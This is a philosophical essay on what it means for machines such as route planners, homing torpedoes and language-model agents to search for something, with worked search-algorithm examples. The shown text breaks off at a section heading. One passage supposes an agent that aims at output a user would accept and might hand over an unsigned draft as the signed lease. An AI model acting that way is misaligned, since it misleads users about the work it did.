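# Searching and Looking For: Whether Machines Seek Anything, and What Attributing Purpose to Them Requires

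## What is being asked when a machine is said to search

English speakers say that machines search, seek and look for things about as freely as they say it of people. A navigation app searches for the quickest way home, a torpedo seeks a ship, and an office assistant built on a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to continue text) looks for a missing contract. Such sentences cause no trouble in daily use, but they become puzzling when compared with a person looking for her keys. She lifts the cushions in order to find the keys, and would stop if they turned up in her coat. Whether anything like this happens in machines is a question for the philosophy of mind and for teleology, the study of ends and goals.

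### Three machines

A route planner stores a map as junctions and the roads between them, each road with a length or driving time. From a starting point, it extends partial routes junction by junction, compares their lengths and checks whether one has reached the destination. At a certain level of detail, this fully describes what happens without using the word "looking". Someone who adds that the planner is looking for a route to York also claims that thousands of separate comparisons make up one activity, that they happen for the sake of an outcome, and that stopping without a route would be a failure rather than just a stop. It is also unclear whose outcome this is, because the driver wants to be in York, while the program may represent York only as a junction number.

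A homing torpedo, unlike the planner, moves through the same world as the thing it is supposed to find. The first one the US Navy used in combat was the Mk 24, nicknamed FIDO, which sank its first U-boat in May 1943. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* explains how it steered. Four hydrophones (underwater microphones) sat around the middle of the body, on the left, right, top and bottom. The body blocked sound from the far side, so a submarine to the left produced a stronger signal in the left hydrophone. A circuit subtracted one signal from the other, and the difference drove a motor that turned the rudder towards the stronger side. Until a strong enough sound arrived, the torpedo ran at a fixed depth.

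One can describe this wiring completely in terms of sound and voltage, without mentioning submarines. Saying that the torpedo is seeking a submarine picks out one item at the far end of the causal chain and treats it as the purpose of the whole process. If the torpedo has a purpose, it can also make a mistake. During the war a homing torpedo chased HMS *Biter*, a British escort carrier, and presumably its circuits were working just as they did when they steered other torpedoes into U-boats. If it was seeking submarines, it was chasing the wrong thing, but if it was seeking loud propellers, it had found one. If it wasn't really seeking anything, the mistake belonged entirely to the people who dropped it. Engineers met a similar difficulty with torpedoes that sent out pulses of sound and steered by the echo, because the surface and bottom of the sea also return echoes. In one design, the Mk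 22, they blanked the receiver for 40 milliseconds after each pulse. The Naval Submarine League describes the unwanted echoes as "effectively false targets", which makes sense only if there is a true target.

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It outputs an action, such as a query or a command to open a file, other software carries the action out, and the result is added to the text from which the model produces its next action. Suppose that a user asks such an agent to find the signed lease for an office in Bristol, and that the log then shows eleven queries, four opened folders and the line "Still looking for the signed version". If the agent is looking for the lease, all of this activity is directed at finding it. But something else might have produced much the same log, such as a tendency towards whatever output a user would accept as a finished job. The two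 would lead to different behaviour if the folders contained an unsigned draft that could pass for the signed lease at a glance. The agent is also a more complicated case than the planner or the torpedo because its log contains a first-person claim of the kind in dispute.

### Meaning, truth and evidence

Three questions about the sentence "The torpedo is seeking the submarine" are easy to confuse: whether its meaning is clear, whether it is true, and what observations would show that it is true.

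Biologists now write in peer-reviewed papers that plants make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. In *The Problem*, Carrie Figdor asks how to read such claims. She argues that the verbs are literal and refer to the same capacities in humans and non-humans. She defends this view in her book *Pieces of Mind*, but a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that it doesn't settle whether the claims are true. "Neurons predict" may use "predict" in exactly the sense that applies to a child or a dog and still be false. Figdor's cases are organisms and their parts, and whether her argument applies to machines is a separate question.

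It also matters what a verb implies. A reader of the website AskPhilosophers described a computer that is "trying" to execute some code but is still waiting for a signal, and asked whether the computer intends to execute it. Louise Antony (2012) replied that the reader had presupposed the answer, because trying involves intending. Anyone who says literally that the computer is trying has already granted it an intention. "Looking for" may also imply an intention.

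If the sentence is true, something in the machine, in its makers or in the people who observe it makes it true. In *Teleology*, Matthew Tugby requires theories of function to specify "worldly truthmakers" for true claims about what things are for. The same requirement is reasonable for claims about goals.

What it takes for a machine to seek something is a separate question from whether the evidence shows that it does. Two engineers can have the complete circuit diagram of the Mk 24 torpedo and the track of every test run, agree on all of it, and still disagree about whether the torpedo seeks anything, and more data would not help them. With a language-model agent, much about the inner workings is also unknown, so people who agree on what a goal is may still disagree about whether the agent has one.

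*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute over whether a system must represent a goal internally to have one. People happily say that a thermostat is "trying" to keep a room warm without asking what is inside it, but some philosophers, among them Jerry Fodor and Ned Block, have argued that internal representation is necessary. If having a goal is only a matter of behaving in the right way, a long enough record of behaviour settles the question, whereas on Fodor's view the record is at best evidence of a goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, separates behaviour, internal representations and mechanisms. In the case of the lease, these would be the files the agent opens, any information about the lease in the model's internal activity, and the process by which that information influences the next query. The book also treats a model's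 reports about itself as weak evidence, so the line "Still looking for the signed version" does little to show that the agent has a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that attributing goals helps to explain and predict what agents do, but identifies fundamental practical and philosophical difficulties in relying on behaviour alone.

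### Intentionality

Much of the argument depends on the word *intentionality*, which philosophers use in a special sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines it as the power of minds and their states to be about things, or to represent them. The Latin root is *tendere*, and the picture behind it is of the mind as a bow that one can aim at different targets. A belief that the keys are in the coat and a fear that they are in the river are both about the keys.

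An intention is different from both of these. It is a particular kind of mental state with a special role in bringing about action. Antony thinks it is produced by a desire for something and a belief about how to get it. All intentions have intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears. So whether a voltage in the torpedo is about a submarine is a different question from whether the torpedo intends to sink one, and a person could consistently answer yes to the first and no to the second. A third word, *intensional* with an s, describes language. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning, which philosophers call a difference in intension.

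Franz Brentano, who brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, noticed that a state of mind can be directed at something that does not exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, for example. Causation is more like kissing, since both sides of the relation must exist. While the torpedo runs at fixed depth, before any sound has reached it, there may be no submarine for miles. If the torpedo is nevertheless seeking a submarine then, its seeking cannot consist in a submarine's acting on it.

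Brentano also held that mental phenomena, and only those, have intentionality. If he was right, a machine without a mind is not directed at anything, however well it steers toward a target. Yet sentences and pictures, which have no minds, are about things because speakers and painters use them to convey what they think. Perhaps the states of machines get their aboutness from people in a similar way.

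Language models complicate this because their output consists of words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Grindrod, who draws on Ruth Millikan's theory that words have functions and are about the world when they perform those functions through a mapping onto it. Grindrod holds that language models produce words by exploiting such a mapping, and that the words therefore have linguistic intentionality. The paper replies that this leaves open whether the models do the mapping intentionally, and so does not show that they have mental properties. The reply seems right as far as it goes. On Grindrod's view, the agent's sentence "The lease is in folder 12" could be about a lease, but that would not show that the agent had been looking for one.

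### Goals, functions and designers' purposes

A goal is what behaviour is aimed at, a function is what a thing or a part of it is for, and a designer's purpose is what the maker intended. People ordinarily use "purpose" for all three, which does little harm unless someone infers one from another.

A clock has a purpose given by its designer, and its parts have functions (the escapement, for example, releases the spring's energy in equal steps), but on one influential view it has no goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) tied purposeful behaviour to feedback from a goal and rejected the opinion that all machines are purposeful. They began with the roulette wheel, whose makers want it to behave without purpose. They granted that the clockmaker has a purpose, but argued that the clock's movement does not strive towards any final condition. The hands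 reach twelve and keep moving. Similarly, they held that a person may use a gun for a definite purpose, but that attaining a goal is not intrinsic to how the gun works.

A thermostat is different, because its operation tends to bring about a particular condition, such as a room at 20 degrees. Tugby says thermostats are "arguably" goal-directed systems, and that the function of the bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms, is to gauge temperature. The designer's purpose may have been comfort, lower heating bills or a product that sells. A thermostat hung directly above a radiator will keep the air around itself at 20 degrees while the rest of the room stays cold. It has then reached the only condition to which its mechanism responds, without achieving the householder's purpose. A strip that has rusted stiff still has the function of gauging temperature but no longer performs it. Tugby argues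 that a theory of functions should be able to distinguish such a malfunction from the absence of any function.

Philosophers disagree about how goals and functions depend on each other. Tugby explores the theory that a thing performs a function when it contributes to a goal of some system. On rival theories, a part's function depends on the history of selection behind it or on its causal role. The clock is awkward for the first theory because its parts seem to have functions but no goal to contribute to. A defender could reply that the system includes the people who use the clock to tell the time.

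One component of the Mk 24 torpedo shows how far goal, function and purpose can diverge. A depth control took over whenever the torpedo rose above a ceiling of about 40 feet. Its function was to keep the torpedo below that depth, and the designers' purpose was to protect ships on the surface. But the ceiling also kept the torpedo away from surfaced submarines. The control sometimes worked against the torpedo's goal if that goal was to hit submarines in general, but served it if the goal was to hit submerged ones, and the circuit diagram is the same in both cases.

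Having a goal in this sense also does not make something an agent. Tugby assumes that scientists who offer functional explanations do not imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent. A person can therefore accept that the thermostat has the goal of 20 degrees and still ask whether it, or the torpedo, looks for anything.

### Four possible answers

When someone says that a machine is looking for something, there are four main views of what has been said:

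- The statement is literally true, and the machine looks for its object in the same sense in which a person looks for her keys.
- It is true only in a derived sense, since the aim belongs to the people who made or use the machine.
- It is a figure of speech, as when people say that water seeks its own level.
- It is true to the extent that treating the machine as a seeker predicts what it will do.

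Antony's short reply of 2012 touches on all of them. She saw no reason why a computer could not, in principle, have beliefs and desires of its own. She held that the computers of the time had only the meaning that their designers and users chose to attribute to them, though she allowed that people may use the word "trying" loosely. She also described Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as rational. One might begin by pretending that a chess computer knows the rules and wants to win. If its moves continue to make sense on that assumption, then, as Antony explains Dennett's view, one is not pretending.

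The answers do not all address the same question. The figure-of-speech view is about what the words mean, and the derived view is about where the aim comes from. Dennett's view changes what it takes for the statement to be true, so someone who accepts it can also call the statement literally true. Figdor regards another reading as the strongest competitor to her own, on which the verb is literal when a scientist applies it to a non-human but refers to something different from what it refers to in people. A single answer need not cover every machine. Someone could think that the route planner searches only in a manner of speaking, that the torpedo's aim is the navy's, and that the case of the agent is still open.

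## What it is to look for something

A person can spend an afternoon looking for keys that melted in an incinerator the week before. She can't carry those keys, because they no longer exist, but she can still look for them. Philosophers of language call verbs that work this way intensional, and "seek" and "look for" are standard examples.

### How "seek" differs from "find"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* describes three marks of an intensional verb. Any one is enough to make a verb intensional, and "seek" has all three.

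Swapping two names for the same person can turn a true sentence about seeking into a false one. Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman stories, may be seeking Superman. Superman is Clark Kent, yet it does not seem to follow that she is seeking Clark Kent. The swap makes no difference with "find", because if Lois has found Superman, she has found Clark Kent, whether or not she realises it. Nathan Salmon argued in 1986 that this difference between the verbs is an illusion. Someone who agrees with him could say that Lois is seeking Clark Kent, and that the sentence sounds false only because it suggests that she would put it that way herself.

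The object can also be unspecific. A farmer may be looking for a horse without looking for any particular horse. A simple test is to add "but no particular one". "He is looking for a horse, but no particular one" makes sense, while "He found a horse, but no particular one" does not. Some sentences can be read either way. "Oedipus is seeking a member of his family" is true if he is seeking Jocasta, who is his mother although he doesn't know it, and also true if he wants to find some relative or other. D'Ambrosio (2017), in *Non-Relational Intentionality*, gives the example of searching for a bear. Every bear has fur of some particular shade, but a person can search for a bear without searching for one of any particular shade. But if a bear attacks him, it must be a particular bear.

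Unspecific seeking leaves open which thing the seeker is to find, but he may still care a good deal about what it is like. People often explain this kind of seeking by saying that any horse will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this convenient explanation is not quite right, because seekers nearly always have further preferences. A farmer looking for a horse would turn down a lame one. The explanation also fails for police who are looking for everyone who was in a room, since it makes little sense to add that any people who were in the room would do.

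Finally, the object of a search need not exist. People can search for a fountain of eternal youth, but they cannot find one unless there is one. Someone might even look for an extraterrestrial to prove that such beings exist. She would prove it by finding one, not merely by looking.

These marks do not always occur together, which matters for machines. Suppose a dehydrated man believes that water quenches thirst and that H2O is a kind of rat poison. He wants water and does not want H2O, but he needs H2O whatever he believes about it. "Need" therefore lacks the name-swapping mark, but it does allow an absent and unspecific object, since a sports team can need a better coach, no particular one, when none is available. A plant can need water in the same way, so something can be related to an absent or unspecific object without having any view of it. If a machine's behaviour showed only those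 two marks, we could not yet tell whether it was seeking something or only needing it. The name-swapping mark is closer to what is special about seeking, because it depends on how the seeker thinks of the object, but it is also the mark that Salmon disputes.

### Hunting lions

The best-known analysis of unspecific seeking comes from Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. He considered the sentence "Ernest is hunting lions", said of a sportsman in Africa. A student of logic might write it like this:

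∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest is hunting x)

The symbol ∃x means "there is at least one thing x such that", and ∧ means "and". The formula is true if there is a particular lion that Ernest is hunting, perhaps one that has escaped from a circus. Usually a lion hunter is not after any particular lion, so the formula misrepresents the sentence. It would also misrepresent "Ctesias is hunting unicorns", but Quine's point is that the problem arises even when the animals hunted exist, as lions do.

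To bring out the difference, he replaced "hunt" with "strive to find" and wrote two formulas:

Relational: ∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest strives that Ernest finds x)

Notional: Ernest strives that ∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest finds x)

The relational and notional formulas contain the same parts in a different order. In the relational formula, "there is a lion" comes outside the description of what Ernest is trying to bring about, so the formula commits the speaker to the existence of a lion and relates Ernest to it. In the notional formula, the lion appears only within that description, so the formula could be true even if no lions existed. Quine gave the parallel case of wanting a sloop when all one wants is "relief from slooplessness". Some languages mark the contrast in their grammar. In Quine's Spanish example, "un perro que habla", with an indicative verb, refers to a particular talking dog that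 the speaker is seeking, while "un perro que hable", with a subjunctive verb, means any dog that talks.

According to Schwarzschild and Zimmermann (2000), such a paraphrase would explain the two readings as differing only in whether "a lion" falls inside or outside the scope of the verb, a kind of ambiguity that logicians already understood. The intensional behaviour of "look for" would then come from the meaning of "endeavour" or "strive", without a separate theory of looking.

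Quine found a fault in his own relational formula and explained it with a story about belief. Ralph has several times glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously, and he thinks the man is a spy. He also knows of a grey-haired, respected member of the community, whom he remembers seeing only once, at the beach, and he would sincerely deny that this man is a spy. They are the same man, Bernard J. Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes that Ortcutt is a spy seems to depend on how we describe Ortcutt, but the relational formula has only the letter x inside "believes that", which carries no description. The same difficulty arises if Ralph sets out to find the man in the brown hat and someone asks whether he is trying to find Ortcutt.

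Quine's repair was to treat relational striving as holding among three things, namely the seeker, the object and an attribute that the seeker strives to make the object have:

∃x (x is a lion ∧ Ernest strives z(Ernest finds z) of x)

Here "z(Ernest finds z)" names the attribute of being found by Ernest. The reference to the lion is now outside the part of the formula that is sensitive to description, so the statement remains true whatever we call the lion.

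The relational reading makes some claims about machines easier to accept. One can say *of* the carrier HMS *Biter* that the torpedo was chasing it without suggesting that the torpedo could represent aircraft carriers. On the notional reading, anyone who says that a torpedo which hasn't yet picked up any sound is seeking a submarine must explain what makes a submarine the thing it is seeking.

Quine noticed that a person can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. The class of unicorns and the class of griffins are both empty, which makes them the same class, so the set of things that would satisfy a seeker cannot determine what the seeker is looking for. Quine used attributes to distinguish the two hunts, although he disliked attributes because nobody had a clear rule for when two of them are the same. He also considered replacing them with sentences, so that a person would believe a certain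 sentence or strive to make it true. The person need not understand the sentence. In his example, a mouse's fear of a cat can be described as its "fearing true" an English sentence. He thought this unnatural but not wrong, like calling a prehistoric ocean current clockwise. By the same reasoning, a sentence that an engineer uses to specify what a machine seeks need not occur anywhere in the machine.

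In 1974, Barbara Partee objected to paraphrasing "look for" as "endeavour to find". If the paraphrase were right, "grope for" and "rummage about for" would presumably mean "endeavour to find" too, but these verbs differ in meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply that accounts for the differences by keeping the original verb and adding a purpose to it. On this view, to grope for a switch is to grope in order to make it true that one finds a switch. Partee also had evidence against a hidden "find" in the grammar of such sentences. "Physics will need some new computers next year" can mean that the need will arise next year, or that next year is when the department should get them, which suggests that "next year" can modify an unspoken "get". "Physics will shop for some new computers next year" can mean only that the shopping will happen next year. Her evidence counts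 against the paraphrase as an account of English grammar, but leaves open the idea that people who look for things are trying to find them.

Paraphrasing "looking for" as "striving to find" does not settle the question about machines, though, because anyone unsure whether a torpedo is looking for a submarine will be just as unsure whether it is striving to find one. If Louise Antony is right that trying involves intending, saying that the torpedo is striving may even be a stronger claim than saying that it is looking. Quine himself called the boundary between those who strive for something and those who do not quite do so "undeniably a vague and obscure affair".

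### Tasks and achievements

Looking and finding differ in kind, not only in whether the object must exist. Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, separated verbs for tasks, such as "hunt", "treat" and "look", from verbs for achievements, such as "find", "cure" and "see". The difference is easy to miss because all of them are active verbs, and philosophers had often taken finding to be a further activity alongside or after looking. Ryle thought this was a mistake. To say that someone found the thimble is to say not only that she did something, such as pointing to a place, but also that a thimble was there when she pointed.

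The distinction between task verbs and achievement verbs shows in the adverbs they take. A birdwatcher can scan a hedgerow slowly, systematically or in vain, but she cannot see the nest slowly or in vain. Some achievements, such as spotting a hawk, happen in an instant, while others, such as keeping it in view, can last an hour. English speakers also blur the distinction by using achievement verbs for tasks that are going well, as when a doctor says he is curing a patient who does not, in the end, recover.

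An achievement can be partly or wholly due to luck. A random jolt may repair a clock, and the first thrust of a spade may turn up treasure. Ryle wrote of the performance, "if any", of the task that goes with an achievement, so it is possible to find something without looking for it. A cleaner who lifts the sofa cushions to vacuum may find the keys, although she wasn't looking for them. It is therefore a mistake to infer what a machine was looking for from what it found. A route planner may have found the shortest way to York, or a torpedo a U-boat, only in the sense that the cleaner found the keys.

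Ryle thought that we expect a person to be able to say, without having to investigate, what she has been engaged in, but not whether she has succeeded. She knows that she has been looking for her passport, but she may be wrong in thinking that the one in her hand is hers. Ryle also thought that doing something with care means being ready to do what the situation calls for, including things that have not come up. A careful driver is ready for a donkey to bolt out of a side street even if he has never thought of donkeys. Similarly, a woman who is really looking for her keys is prepared to try the car if they are not in the house, and to stop if a neighbour holds them up at the window, even if she has not thought of either possibility in advance.

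In a 1965 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Ryle argued that theories in the style of chemistry or mechanics leave out something essential to action. He held that actions deserve good, medium or bad marks, whereas a mere reaction neither succeeds nor fails. This leaves open whether a torpedo itself could deserve such marks, or only the people who launched it.

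### The red flower

Searching may seem to differ from walking about because the searcher has something in mind, such as a picture of the thing she is after. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to his students in Cambridge in the 1930s, Wittgenstein discussed a man who is given the order "fetch me a red flower from that meadow". He asked how the man knows what sort of flower to bring when he has been given only a word.

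A man told to fetch a red flower from a meadow might carry a red image in his mind and compare the flowers with it until he finds a match. Wittgenstein agreed that people can search this way, but pointed out that the image need not be mental. The man could carry a chart that pairs colour names with coloured squares, run his finger from the word "red" to its square, and look for a flower of that colour. Usually, though, he would use neither an image nor a chart. He would walk into the meadow, look around, and pick a red flower without comparing it with anything.

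A person must sometimes be able to act on a word directly, without first calling up an image as a sample. Wittgenstein argued for this using the order "imagine a red patch", in reply to the idea that a person must compare things with such an image even when she doesn't notice doing so. If nobody could obey an order containing the word "red" without first calling up a red image, a person would have to imagine a red patch to prepare for imagining one, and so would already have obeyed the order.

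This shows that the picture is not necessary. Wittgenstein also doubted that it would be sufficient. If a mental image seems to give a word life, we can imagine replacing it with an image painted on a piece of paper. The painted image provides a sample just as well, but nobody supposes that a piece of paper makes a dead sign live. Wittgenstein concluded that the mental image had seemed powerful only because it was mysterious. He thought that if anything gives a sign its life, it is the use that people make of it.

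Applied to machines, the example shows that an inner picture of the object is neither necessary nor sufficient for searching. A sorting machine may have a colour sample in its memory and compare each passing flower with it, as the man does with his chart, but whether the machine is looking for red flowers remains an open question.

The argument works only against samples that the searcher must consult and compare. Someone who thinks that searching requires an internal representation, as Jerry Fodor did, can reply that the man's nervous system represents the colour red and that this representation guides his steps. The order to imagine a red patch does not refute this reply, because a state can guide behaviour without anyone looking at it first. Wittgenstein did not deny that such mechanisms exist, but he treated them as a matter for psychology and thought the puzzle about meaning would remain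 even after psychologists had described them.

### Searching and groping

In manuscripts from 1929 and 1930, some of which his editor later published as *Philosophical Remarks*, Wittgenstein set a stronger condition. He held that one can search only in a space, and only where there is a method of searching. Schulte (2024), in a review of *Wittgenstein's Philosophy in 1929*, recalls Bertrand Russell's observation that Wittgenstein used "space" for "collections of possibilities", so the space need not be physical. For lost keys, the space is all the places they could be, and the method may be as simple as going from room to room. For a forgotten three-digit code, the space is the thousand possible codes, and one method is to try them in order.

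A chapter by Pascal Zambito, which Schulte reviews, contrasts searching in a space with groping in the dark, and considers what it could mean to search *for* a space. A woman who has looked in the kitchen knows that the bedroom is left, but a person who lacks the space does not know what is left to try, or what trying it would be. Wittgenstein was thinking a lot about mathematics at the time. A pupil who has learned long division can look for the answer to a sum because she has a method for reaching it. A mathematician facing a wholly new kind of problem has no such method, and on this view is not searching in the same sense. Schulte finds a related idea discussed in the same book, that a statement has a definite sense only if we have some understanding of how we would verify it.

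This is too strict as an account of how people use the word. Mathematicians spent more than three centuries looking for a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and few would deny that they were looking just because nobody had a method. Someone who feels along a wall for a light switch in an unfamiliar room is both groping and searching, and Partee included "groping for" among her examples of search verbs. It is easier to defend the more moderate claim that the less a person can tell what remains to be tried, the less her search differs from wandering. Even if searching did require a space and a method, that would do little to set people apart from machines, because computers are very good at working through a fixed set of possibilities in order.

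### Meno's puzzle

A puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno* seems to show that nobody can look for anything she does not already know. After he and Meno fail to say what virtue is, Socrates, who claims not to know, proposes that they look for the answer together. Meno asks how Socrates can look for something when he does not know at all what it is, and how he would recognise it if he came across it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma: a person cannot look for what she knows, because she has no need to, or for what she does not know, because she does not know what to look for.

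Socrates replies that the soul learned everything before birth and that what we call learning is recollection. To support this, he questions an uneducated slave boy until the boy sees how to draw a square with twice the area of another. Few philosophers now accept the doctrine, and there is a simpler answer for ordinary searches. "Knowing what one is looking for" can mean being able to say which thing it is and where it is, or being able to tell when one has found it. A search needs only the second kind of knowledge. The woman who has lost her keys knows what would count as finding them but not where they are. In Sophocles' play, Oedipus searches for the killer of King Laius knowing what the man did but not who he is, and an old herdsman's testimony is enough to show him that he himself is the killer.

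Recent work on the meaning of "seek" fits this answer well. Graeme Forbes, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, classifies searches by what would happen if they succeeded. As a first approximation, a person is searching for a woollen sweater, but no particular one, if and only if every course of events in which her search succeeds includes her finding a woollen sweater. Friederike Moltmann and Mark Richard have proposed similar conditions. None of these conditions requires that the seeker has already encountered the sweater, or that one exists. Although neither a hunt for unicorns nor a hunt for griffins will ever succeed, on such an account the two differ because success would require finding different things.

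However, it can be hard to say exactly what counts as success. If Perseus is seeking a mortal gorgon, then on Moltmann's account he is also seeking a gorgon, since every success would include finding one. But finding an immortal gorgon would not be a success. By the same reasoning, an agent looking for a signed lease is also looking for a lease, but an unsigned draft should not end its search. If it does stop at a draft, its behavior in other cases helps show whether it made a mistake or was looking for something less specific. A mistake is more likely if it regularly puts drafts back when it notices that the signature is missing.

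A searcher can also have a condition of success without being able to recognise when it has been met. A prospector may be unable to tell gold from pyrite and have to send his samples to a laboratory, but he is still looking for gold, and only gold would make his search successful. Recognition can therefore be fallible, and other people can do part of it. But it would be odd to say that a man was looking for gold if nothing he or anyone else could learn about a stone would affect whether he kept it. Looking for something seems to require some sensitivity to success, even if it doesn't require reliability. Computer scientists build a test for success, called the goal test, into their search procedures. Whether this test amounts to recognition in the relevant sense is a further question.

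The answer to Meno works less well for the search that prompted his question. Someone who wants to know what virtue is has no finished test for checking proposed definitions, because such a test would already be much of what she is looking for. But she can reject a definition that makes a cruel act virtuous, and she can notice when two of her convictions conflict. People often begin a search with a partial test of this kind and improve it as they go.

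### Conditions for looking for something

The examples suggest five conditions. None of the writers discussed above proposes all five as a definition, and some would reject at least one.

1. The object may be absent. Whatever makes the activity a search must be able to hold when nothing of the kind sought is nearby, or when no such thing exists. This is the least disputed condition for notional seeking, and it causes trouble for the view that having a goal is just steering by signals from the goal-object. It is not sufficient, since a plant can need water in a drought.

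2. The seeker looks for the object under some description. Lois seeks Superman and not Clark Kent, and one can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins. Salmon rejects the evidence from names. Those who accept it can still disagree about what it takes to have a description, and Quine's mouse suggests that it does not take a language.

3. The seeker can recognise success, at least in part. Recognition may go wrong, and it need not involve comparing the object with an inner picture. How much of it the seeker must do for herself is disputed, because the prospector leaves most of it to a laboratory.

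4. Success or failure would change what the seeker does. The woman would stop if her keys turned up in her coat, and would try the car if they were not in the house. Few people would deny that searching normally involves this. It needs some care, since a person who finds one witness may go on looking for the others, and someone who is exhausted may give up without having failed. The dispute is about whether such responsiveness is only evidence of an aim or is all that having an aim consists in.

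5. An aim explains the conduct. The woman lifts the cushions in order to find her keys, while the cleaner makes the same movements in order to clean. This is the most disputed of the conditions. Quine's word for it was "strive", and he admitted that he could not say where striving begins. For a machine, it is also unclear whether the aim would have to be the machine's own, or whether an aim that belongs to its maker or user would be enough.

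## Search as a procedure that computers carry out

Computer scientists can define search without mentioning aims or striving. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave a well-known definition in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, published in 1976. They held that stating a problem means designating a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test.

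They offered this as an answer to Meno's puzzle, since a person can know how to test for something without knowing how to produce it. Any chess player can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a rule that generates only winning moves from the opening position, so players and programs have to generate legal moves and judge, often wrongly, where they lead.

Programmers write search procedures out in full, so we can go through a procedure step by step and check whether it meets each of the five conditions for looking for something.

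### A small search problem

A search problem consists of a set of states, the moves that lead from one state to another, a state to start from, and a goal test. In route planning, each move also has a weight, such as a distance or a driving time. Suppose a map has four places, S, A, B and G. The route starts at S, and the goal test checks whether a place is G. The roads from S to A and from A to G have weights of 1 and 5, so the route through A has a total weight of 6. The roads from S to B and from B to G have weights of 2 and 3, so the route through B has a total weight of 5.

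Breadth-first search visits places in order of how many roads they are from the start. It keeps a queue of places, takes the one at the front, and adds any new places one road further on to the back. Taking a place from the queue and following the roads out of it is called expanding it. Here the procedure expands S and adds A and then B. It expands A next, reaches G, and returns the route S–A–G at a cost of 6. It misses the lower-cost route because it compares routes only by their number of roads, and both have two.

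A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, also uses an estimate of the remaining cost from each place to G. Suppose the estimates are 4 from S, 5 from A and 3 from B. For each place it has reached, A* adds the estimate to the cost so far, and it always continues from the place with the lowest total.

| Step | Place taken | Places waiting, with cost so far + estimate |
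|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | B: 2 + 3 = 5; A: 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 | B | G: 5 + 0 = 5; A: 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 3 | G, which passes the goal test | A: 1 + 5 = 6 |

A* returns S–B–G at a cost of 5 without expanding A. Skipping A is safe because no estimate is higher than the true remaining cost. Getting from A to G therefore costs at least 5, so any route through A costs at least 6, which is more than the route already found.

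On a map this small the saving is trivial, but the number of possible routes grows very quickly with their length. If ten roads lead out of every place, there are a million routes six roads long. Newell and Simon thought that the task of intelligence was to prevent this explosion by choosing well what to try next.

Now suppose someone deletes G and the two roads that lead to it, but gives the procedures the same instructions. Breadth-first search expands S, A and B, empties its queue and reports failure. A* does the same in the order S, B, A, still using estimates of the distance to the deleted G.

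### Is the procedure looking for G?

The run without G meets the first condition, that the object may be absent. A search procedure can run even when its object does not exist, just as a person can hunt unicorns. The procedure needs only a test and some candidates to apply it to.

It also meets a version of the second condition, that the seeker looks for the object under a description. If two surveyors recorded the same junction separately, the map might list it as both 4071 and 5520. A program with the goal 5520 would then pass through 4071 without stopping, much as Lois Lane can walk past Clark Kent while seeking Superman. Searches for different missing places can also differ, as hunting unicorns differs from hunting griffins. On the map without G, a breadth-first search for G and one for another missing place, H, would expand the same three places in the same order. They would differ only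 in the letter that the goal test compares, and an observer could not tell them apart unless someone added G or H to the map. But a number or letter to match is a very thin description. Lois thinks of Superman as the man who flies, and would use that to recognise him.

The goal test seems to provide the recognition that the third condition requires. The procedure also responds to success and failure, as the fourth requires, by stopping when a place passes the test and reporting failure when no places are left. But it responds to much less than the woman looking for her keys does. It cannot try places that are not on its map, and it goes on comparing routes even if the driver decides to stay at home. A programmer could add steps that request a bigger map or check whether the driver still wants to go, and the program would then respond to more of what matters to a search, but the definition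 of a search procedure does not require such steps.

The fifth condition, that an aim explains the conduct, is harder to judge. A* takes B before A because 5 is less than 6. This fully explains the step, just as the wiring explains the movement of the torpedo's rudder, but it does not explain why the program compares those numbers. It compares them because somebody wanted a short route to G and chose a rule that would find one. An aim is therefore part of the explanation, but so far it is only the programmer's aim.

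### What the goal test specifies

We have treated S, A, B and G as places, but the same graph could represent four positions in a sliding puzzle, or four stages of a chemical synthesis with the price of each reaction. The program would make the same comparisons and return the same answer. If one user takes the graph to be a road map and another takes it to be a chemical synthesis, nothing in the run shows which of them is right about what G is.

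The program's goal test determines which stored item will end the run, whether or not anyone interprets it. The procedure behaves differently depending on whether the test compares an item with G or with A. The reader adds the connection between the stored item and a town.

Newell and Simon said that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, a system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. By this standard, a junction number in a route planner designates a record in the planner's memory. Whether it also designates York depends on how the planner is connected to the world. If a flood closes every road into York, a planner that uses a fixed map will return the same route as the day before, while one that receives live traffic reports will change its answer. By this definition, a program can therefore be about something outside itself without anyone interpreting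 it, though some philosophers would say that such dependence is not enough.

The definition does not easily cover objects that do not exist, because nothing can affect or depend on a nonexistent place. Newell and Simon could reply that stating a problem means designating a test rather than an object, and that the test exists whether or not anything passes it. That seems the best account of the search for the missing G. But the test applies to symbols in the machine, so anyone who claims that the program is looking for a nonexistent *town* still has to explain what makes it a test for a town.

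### McDermott's warning about names

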